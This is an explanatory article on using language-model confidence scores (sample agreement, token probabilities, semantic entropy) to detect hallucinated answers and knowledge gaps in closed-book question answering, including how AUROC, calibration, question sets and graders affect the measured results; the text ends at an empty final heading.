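# Using LLM confidence scores to detect hallucinations and the limits of a model's knowledge in open-domain question answering

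## What a confidence score is and what it is used to detect

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text one piece at a time. It usually answers when asked a factual question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. A confidence score is a number assigned to an answer, or to a question before the model answers it, that should be higher when the model is more likely to be right. The score can be used to detect likely wrong answers by flagging those that score below a threshold.

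Most tests of such detectors use closed-book question answering, in which the model sees only the question. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* Most earlier work had either given the model an article containing the answer or let it look one up. Roberts and colleagues did neither, so that the test score would show how much knowledge the model had stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The setting also suits the study of confidence because there is no document to check the answer against, so any signal has to come from the model.

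### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, set it out:

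P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token given the question, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36.

Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the software picks the most likely token more often. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it picks that token less often. At temperatures close to zero, it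 picks the most likely token practically every time.

This procedure does not check whether the model has the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the distribution of text, and in ordinary text a question about a birthday is followed by a date. Dates in general therefore become probable, even where the training text gave no reason to prefer one of them.

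Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider using the model's probabilities to sort valid statements from false ones, and show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the error rate of this sorting, minus two correction terms. The first term is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, as with the 364 wrong dates for each birthday. The second measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining. The sorting has to fail where the facts follow no pattern so, for example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of text. Later training could in principle teach the model to give that reply in the right places, but they argue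 that it largely fails to, because most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

How often a model hedges when it lacks a fact can depend on the language of the question. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each in Arabic and in English. For facts it lacked, Llama-3.1-8B hedged on 51.5% of the Arabic questions and 5.0% of the English ones.

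### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination here means a wrong answer to a factual question, presented as fact. An abstention, such as "I don't know", does not count. Li and colleagues grade responses similarly. They use a language model to label each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and they exclude abstentions when scoring detectors.

The word "hallucination" also covers errors in which a model misreports a document it was given, such as when its summary of an article includes a figure that the article contradicts. These errors are usually called intrinsic hallucinations. Their counterpart, extrinsic hallucination, has varying definitions. Kalai and colleagues define it as output that contradicts the training data or external reality, while *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) repeats an older definition, fabrication that no one can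 verify. The practical difference between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is large, because someone checking a summary can compare it with the article, which requires a different kind of tool from a confidence score.

Researchers have used the term "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited 91 papers with the term in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a separate task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said the two tasks should be kept separate, but only 4 said their own work did this.

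The definition matters because if "hallucination" meant an error about which the model is confident by every measure, a low confidence score could never detect one. Under the definition used here, an answer can be worded confidently and still have a low score. DeepSeek-V3 gave each of the three birthdays without hedging, but the disagreement among them is a good reason to distrust them all.

### Is the answer right, and does the model know?

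Hallucination detection is the task of judging whether a particular answer is right. Knowledge-boundary detection is the task of judging whether the model knows the answer at all. The knowledge boundary separates the questions a given model can answer correctly from memory from those it cannot. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes a related distinction between confidence and uncertainty. It defines a confidence score as a function s(x, a) that takes a question x and an answer a and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a is correct. Uncertainty depends only on x and is the spread of the model's probabilities over all possible answers. Knowledge-boundary detection also doesn't require a particular answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this task to 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues,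 who trained models to use the question to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer.

Testing either kind of detector requires a working definition of what a model "knows". Aijaz and colleagues sample eight answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They label a fact known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% are, and unknown otherwise. If all eight answers are usable, a known fact has at least six correct answers and an unknown fact has at most one.

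The two questions have different answers when a model guesses correctly. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday but happens to pick the right date. A hallucination detector should let the answer through because it is correct, but a boundary detector should still flag the question. Such luck is uncommon on obscure facts. Models that answer directly gave the right answer at least once in eight tries for 2 to 4% of the facts that Aijaz and colleagues labelled unknown. For models that first write out their reasoning, the figure was 8 to 9%, partly because they sometimes reached the right answer while reasoning and then abandoned it.

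A model can also hallucinate about a fact it knows. For example, it may give the right year for a treaty in seven samples and a wrong one in the eighth. *CalibraRL* (2026) notes that one incorrect response does not necessarily mean that the knowledge is missing. To measure how much a single sample can mislead, Aijaz and colleagues compared labels based on one answer with labels based on all eight. The two agreed at least 98.9% of the time for unknown facts, but only 57 to 79% of the time, depending on the model, for known and weak facts together. Some of that drop occurs because one answer is either right or wrong and can never produce the label "weak". Still, a single wrong answer is decent evidence that a model lacks a fact mainly when such gaps are common, as they were in this study, where the models lacked 67 to 93% of the facts.

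The boundary of a model's knowledge also depends on the task, the subject and the wording of the prompt, as *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its definition. Calling a fact "known" therefore means only that the model knows it when asked in a particular way.

A lack of knowledge also does not always show up as uncertainty. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors in which the model's probability is spread over right and wrong answers from errors in which it is concentrated on a false one. In a third kind of error, the model would answer reliably given the right cue, but the context makes a competing cue more probable. A confidence score that measures uncertainty has a fair chance of detecting the first kind. For the second kind, the model's confidence may well be high, because it has in effect learned something false.

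### Where a score comes from, and who can get it

There are four sources.

- **Sampled answers.** One can put the same question to the model several times and measure how far the answers agree, for instance with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their disagreement.
- **The model's own statement.** One can ask the model how sure it is and take the words or the percentage it gives, its verbalised confidence.
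- **Token probabilities.** One can read the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, or ask the model whether its answer is correct and read P(True), the probability it gives to the word "True".
- **Hidden states.** One can train a probe, a small classifier, on the internal numbers that the model computes while processing the text, so that it predicts whether the answer is correct.

Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the text the model returns, which is enough for the first two sources. Gray-box methods also need token probabilities, and white-box methods need the model's internals. Anyone who runs a model with published weights has all of this access. Customers of closed commercial APIs have much less, and in some respects less than they had in 2025.

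According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), no leading commercial interface provides hidden states. The paper tested 27 methods on open models but only 8 of them on commercial ones, because the rest needed token probabilities or model internals. Access to token probabilities varies by provider. Anthropic has never offered them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a new feature for Google's developers in July 2025. When J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that this was intended for all 3.x models. In *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, OpenAI tells them to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Developers can therefore get token probabilities from GPT-6.1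 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only by switching off reasoning, and cannot get them from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not allow that setting.

That leaves repeated sampling and stated confidence as the two sources that work nearly everywhere, which is one reason the comparison between them matters in practice. Even sampling is restricted, because OpenAI applies the same rule to temperature, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. A customer can ask the same question ten times but cannot choose how much the answers vary, so a result obtained at a temperature of 0.7 may not apply to these models.

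Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a separate model to predict whether a response is correct without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. They trained it on responses from seven language models.

### How to tell a good score from a bad one

The share of a detector's flags that are right can overstate how well it works. On the facts that Aijaz and colleagues used, a detector that declared every question unknown would be right 67 to 93% of the time without distinguishing known facts from unknown ones. Researchers therefore mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

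Three correct answers might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers might have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in five of them, all except the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered this way, counting a tie as half a pair, so here it is 5/6, or 0.83. For comparison, Hayes and colleagues report 0.862 for their external model on new responses from the seven models it was trained on.

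AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of answers with similar scores, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty answers have a score of 0.9, and 45 of them (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. The other 40 have a score of 0.5, and 18 of them (45%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

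A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for detecting wrong answers. In the five-answer example, the model is right three times out of five. If every answer gets a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 60% of the answers are right. But every right answer then ties with every wrong one, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help decide which answer to doubt.

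Scores can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Dividing the original five scores by ten gives scores from 0.03 to 0.09. The AUROC is still 0.83 because their order is the same, but the scores are now far too low as probabilities. They average 0.06 while the accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.54 with all five in one group. Careful evaluations therefore report both figures. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), for example, reports an ECE of 0.128 and an AUROC of 0.742 for one of its baseline models. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because multiplying the reduced scores by ten puts them back on a sensible scale, whereas no rescaling can rank five identical scores.

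## Choosing the questions and grading the answers

Calculating the AUROC of a confidence score requires knowing which answers are right. Testers need questions with reliable reference answers, a way to compare the model's answers with them, and a rule for replies such as "I don't know". They also have to grade each model's answers separately, because one model may get a question right that another gets wrong. Changing the grader alone can make an apparently good detector look barely better than guessing.

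### The question sets

Much of the evidence on detectors comes from two older question sets. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google. NQ-Open is the closed-book version of Natural Questions.

Both sets are now too easy for leading models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) already described them that way, and *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) calls them saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the sets to distinguish between them. Small open models still get many questions wrong. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade answers, Mistral-7B correctly answered about 65% of the TriviaQA questions and 39% of the NQ-Open questions.

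Saturation is a particular problem for testing detectors because the test requires wrong answers, and on an easy question set many of the apparent ones come from faulty references. Suppose that 3% of 1,000 reference answers are faulty and that a model answers 95% of the questions correctly. It makes 50 real errors, but the grader also marks about 28 right answers wrong, so over a third of the apparent errors are not real. The evaluation then penalizes a detector for correctly giving those 28 answers high confidence scores.

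PopQA adds a measure of how obscure each question is. Its questions come from the database Wikidata, which stores facts as subject, relation and object, and its popularity ratings come from Wikipedia page views (*When Not to Trust Language Models*, 2022). On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was right 16% of the time and a version of GPT-3 was right 19% of the time. Researchers can use the ratings to check whether a confidence score detects errors or only obscure subjects. However, the questions cover only the kinds of relation that Wikidata records.

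Wei and colleagues, at OpenAI, built SimpleQA to be hard. Each of its 4,326 questions has a single short answer that should not change over time. The question writers looked at four responses to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered each remaining question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed only if the two answers agreed.

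To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong, but 15 were actually correct and 13 were the third person's own mistakes. The other 28 exposed real faults, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagree, so Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. Because the questions were also selected for difficulty, error rates on SimpleQA, such as GPT-4o's 60.8%, are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

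Haas and colleagues found more problems, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Near-duplicates like these are a problem when training a probe, because a random split can put almost the same question in both the training and test data. SimpleQA Verified keeps one question per source page, drops near-duplicates, balances topics and answer types, and corrects or removes questions whose sources conflict. Haas and colleagues also dropped 809 questions because the source websites had adopted controls on how AI companies use their content.

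Haas and colleagues kept only 1,000 questions, favouring those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Cleaning had made the set easier, and this selection made it harder by about as much, so average scores hardly changed. But GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original set, as one would expect, because its own errors had helped select the questions.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions based on the interests of many users, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data, so an error is less likely to mean that the fact was missing from the model's training data. Cheng and colleagues dropped any question that at least one of five open-weight models answered correctly, and three people checked each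 of the rest. This keeps the set hard for commercial models, but it also makes the set nearly useless for testing detectors on those five models, because they should give very few right answers for a detector to separate from the wrong ones.

In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of FACTS Parametric questions correctly, GPT-5 55.7% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.5%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best models probably miss fewer of its questions now.

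### Grading by word overlap, by a model and by people

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to count the words it shares with the reference. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a measure originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The score combines the two:

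F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Answers below a threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5, count as wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of how grading by word overlap fails. When the question was when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model's answer was "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was "1813". One of the twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. In another example, the answer was "23 episodes" and the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. When the reference is a single word, even a correct answer fails this threshold if it has six or more words.

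A model judge is a second language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. *The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human graders on 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions. Three people graded each answer, and their consensus was that 70 were hallucinations. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall. Precision is the share of answers flagged as hallucinations by an automatic grader that people also flagged, and recall is the share of answers flagged by people that the automatic grader also flagged.

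| Grader | Answers flagged | People agreed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
| Model judge | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 |

Each grader accepted only three of the answers that people rejected. But ROUGE-L rejected 100 answers that people accepted, while the judge rejected 24. Overall, the judge agreed with people on 173 of the 200 answers and ROUGE-L on 97, close to the 100 expected from random guessing.

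These error rates apply only to the sample, which deliberately over-represents answers on which the two graders disagreed. The disagreement is still large across the whole set. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct and the judge counted 39.0%. With five examples of short answers in the prompt, the figures were closer, at 20.9% and 35.8%.

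The choice of grader also affects the detectors' measured performance. The next table shows AUROCs on NQ-Open with no examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average, and EigenScore measures how much the model's hidden states vary across sampled answers.

| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, judge | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, judge |
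|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

Among the established detectors, perplexity on Mistral falls the most, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9% drop, but that is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%. It may be more telling that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

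Not every result got worse when the judge graded the answers. Perplexity's score barely changed for Llama on NQ-Open, and semantic entropy's AUROC for Llama on TriviaQA rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Semantic entropy was the most stable detector overall.

The last row of the table shows that, under ROUGE-L, answer length alone beat every more elaborate detector in the study on NQ-Open. This is unsurprising because ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. In a separate test, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC on this set from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

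Answer length still helped detect wrong answers when the judge graded them. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral over three question sets, below semantic entropy (0.732) but above EigenScore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635). For Llama it was 0.721, well below perplexity (0.784) and semantic entropy (0.773). Wrong answers tended to be longer, possibly because models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent and because one error leads to others. A new detector should at least beat this baseline, which takes almost no compute.

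### When the grader and the score err together

A grader that makes mistakes does not necessarily make a comparison of scores unfair. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out when it does. In the harmless case, the grader's errors have nothing to do with the confidence score. Let p be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to:

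measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

If p and q are both 0.9, a score with a true AUROC of 0.8 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.7 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher measured AUROC. This holds whenever p + q is more than 1 and there are enough answers to average out chance.

Bias in the grader is harmful when the confidence score shares it. Suppose a grader marks every long answer wrong and every short one right. If one confidence score is just higher for short answers, while another separates right answers from wrong ones, this grader can make the first score look better.

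| Answer | Truth | Grader's label | Score based on length | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Right | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long | Right | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Short | Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Measuring against the grader's labels instead of the truth raises the AUROC of the length-based score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of the good score from 1 to 0.75. The useless score therefore looks better than the good one, and grading more answers in the same way would not change that.

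Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they tested eight scores on four models and four question sets, using seven graders. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length did well as a score under graders based on word overlap and came last under model judges. The probability of the whole answer is also biased by length, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. To decide which graders to trust, they had each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B graded by four people. The two model-based graders agreed best with the human grades.

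It is not obvious why length came last under model judges here but was competitive in *The Illusion of Progress*, though the prompts may be part of the reason. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably lets length vary less than the other study's request for an answer "as briefly as possible".

Model judges can share biases with a confidence score too. If the same model grades the answers and helps compute the score, it may make the same mistakes in both. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that vocabulary or writing style could influence both a judge and the confidence a model states in words, which would distort a comparison between stated confidence and sample agreement. They recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

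Such checks have generally been reassuring for short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade every model on FACTS Parametric, including Gemini models, but the ranking stayed the same when they added GPT and Grok models as judges. Grading has been less reliable for numerical answers. Haas and colleagues found that the original SimpleQA grader treated near misses inconsistently, so they added acceptable ranges to the numerical references. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The original grader rejected 8,333, but the revised one accepts it.

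### Replies that do not answer

Studies treat abstentions differently. Li and colleagues exclude them, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. With five examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. Its accuracy was 29.2% with these refusals counted as errors and would be 36.1% without them. Refusals made up about 27% of the responses counted as hallucinations.

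This may also partly explain why answer length worked as a detector for Llama. A sentence declining to answer is longer than the one- or two-word answers in the examples, so length could partly be detecting refusals. Refusals can't explain much of the result for Mistral, which declined only 117 times.

The rule can also favour one kind of score over another without changing how well either detects false statements. In the earlier AUROC example, the right answers all scored between 0.4 and 0.9, and five of the six pairs were in the right order. Suppose we add two questions to which the model always replies "I don't know". Its samples agree perfectly, so sample agreement might give both replies a score of 1. If these replies count as hallucinations, there are 12 pairs instead of 6, but still only 5 are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.42. A model that states its confidence might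 instead give both replies 0.1. Then 11 of the 12 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

Excluding abstentions avoids this but leaves each model with a different set of questions. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%. Both were right on about 54% of the questions they attempted, but Claude Opus 4 was right on 19.2% of the whole set and GPT-5 on 50.9%. A detector tested on Claude's attempted answers has to find the errors that remain after the model has abstained, which may well be the harder ones to detect. Exclusion is still the better choice under the definition of hallucination used here, as long as the study reports how often each model abstained.

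Some replies are hard to classify. Under the original SimpleQA rules, a reply that names the right footballer but adds a second, hedged guess counts as wrong. The revised grader looks for the answer the reply finally commits to, and marks the reply as not attempted if there isn't one.

### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Testing a knowledge-boundary detector requires a label for each question rather than each answer. Aijaz and colleagues used the share of right answers among several samples, which is more reliable than a single answer. But this share doesn't show whether a model that fails never learned the fact or learned it but cannot retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to distinguish the two cases.

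The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each of 13 models answered several questions about each fact, with eight answers sampled per question at a temperature of 1. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

In this study, a fact counts as stored if the model can produce it when given the passage that leads up to it in the original article, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed at the end of the passage. The model counts as knowing the fact if it correctly answers all four questions about it without the passage. Two questions ask for the club and two ask for the band, each with different wording.

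GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But leading models could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first, and even with reasoning they failed on 11 to 12%. Smaller models more often had not stored the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model.

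Gemini 3 Pro stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. GPT-5 recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order of the article (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, which suggests that the model had stored the association but could not produce the answer unaided.

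Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would therefore count as storing 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The passage might also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the passage gave away.

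The results for reasoning still suggest a real difference between facts a model has stored but does not at first recall and facts it has not stored. Among facts that models built for reasoning did not know at first, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of those they had stored and at most about 20% of those they had not. More varied guessing does not seem to explain this, since the models' answers became more consistently correct with reasoning.

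The right label depends on what happens to a flagged question. If it goes to a search engine, the share of correct samples is a good label because it directly measures whether the model can answer the question as asked. If the model could instead reason for longer, a label for whether the model has stored the fact is more helpful, because reasoning recovers the answer far more often when it has. Labeling stored facts costs more, at about $500 to run the full test on one leading model, and requires a source text for every fact.

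## Measuring agreement across sampled answers

DeepSeek-V3 gave conflicting answers about a birthday, which showed that it was guessing. Methods based on sample agreement apply the same check to any question. They ask the question in a separate conversation each time so that the model cannot copy its earlier answers.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why agreement across sampled answers should indicate what a model knows. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times. After "John Smith is a", many occupations are about equally probable. Sampled completions will therefore mostly agree about Messi but vary for John Smith.

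The method assumes that a model's sampled answers agree when it has learned the correct answer and vary when it hasn't. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it in every sample, and one that has learned several correct answers may alternate between them. Guesses are also more likely to agree when there are fewer plausible answers. Two random guesses would match half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about once in 365 tries on a birthday.

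### Checking one answer against the others

The simplest score is the share of samples that match the main answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) calls this the exact match rate. If the main answer is "Lisbon" and 12 of 15 further samples are also "Lisbon", the score is 12/15, or 0.8. Calculating the score requires only the text of the answers and takes almost no computation, but it counts "Lisbon, Portugal" as a disagreement.

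A more lenient version uses a natural language inference model, usually a small one trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The score is one minus the average probability that the main answer and a sample contradict each other.

SelfCheckGPT applies the same idea to longer responses by checking each sentence of the main response against the samples. Manakul and colleagues tested five ways of doing this:

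- Find the most similar sentence in each sample and average the similarities.
- Write multiple-choice questions about the main response, have another model answer them from the main response and from each sample, and count the mismatches.
- Count how often each word appears across all the responses, and flag sentences that contain a rare one.
- Use a natural language inference model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
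- Ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, scoring 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply.

With the last method, a sentence that 14 of 20 samples fail to support gets a score of 0.7. A high score means the sentence is probably false, so one minus the score can serve as a confidence score.

For their test, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. For each subject, it wrote one main passage at a temperature of 0 and 20 samples at a temperature of 1. Human annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences in the main passages accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong.

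The published results are areas under the precision-recall curve, not AUROCs. This area is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves to catch more of the target sentences. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of target sentences, which is 0.73 for finding false sentences and 0.27 for finding accurate ones.

| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
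| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| Contradiction | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| Asking a language model | 0.934 | 0.671 |

The sampling methods in the table used only text, yet they beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. Some of the passages were easy to catch because GPT-3 had invented them completely, so Manakul and colleagues also ran a test that excluded them and looked only for entirely wrong sentences in the rest. On this harder task, the method of asking a language model scored 0.532, compared with 0.297 for guessing. Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 0.653, so agreement among samples is a useful but imperfect substitute for a reference text.

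### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, developed the method further.

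Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. "October 1998" and "1998" therefore belong in different groups, because "1998" does not entail "October 1998". The entailment model also takes the question as input, because "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as an answer to a question about the capital of France. The software takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of each existing group until it finds a match. If there is no match, the answer starts a new group.

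If P(c) is the weight of group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if every sample has the same meaning, and highest if the weight is spread evenly over as many groups as there are samples.

There are two ways to calculate P(c). The probability-weighted form adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and divides by the total for all groups, so that the values of P(c) sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues first adjust each answer's probability for its length, because otherwise long answers would count for less. The count-only form, which they call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group and needs no token probabilities.

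Suppose ten samples answer a question about where a composer was born. Six mean Vienna, three mean Salzburg and one means Graz. The count-only form gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers are worded differently, the entropy over the exact strings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. It would be the same if the answers named ten different cities. Grouping the answers by city removes the 1.40 nats that come from wording alone and leaves the 0.90 that come from disagreement about the city.

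The probability-weighted form can give a different result from the same ten answers. If the token probabilities give the three cities weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues used in 2023 averages −ln P(c) over the groups without weighting them, which gives 1.34 for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold from one paper may therefore not suit another paper's version of the score.

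The maximum entropy also rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five to 2.30 for ten. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) therefore divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which gives 0.39 in the example. Bouchard and Chauhan do the same and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score of 0.61. The score ranges from 0 to 1, but it is not an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

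Semantic entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, so it doesn't measure how well the samples support a particular answer. If the model's main answer is Graz, the entropy is still 0.90, even though only one of the ten samples supports that answer. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) avoids this mismatch by taking the final answer from the group with the most weight. Entropy then separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did when the final answer was generated separately, as is usual.

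### The original results and their limit

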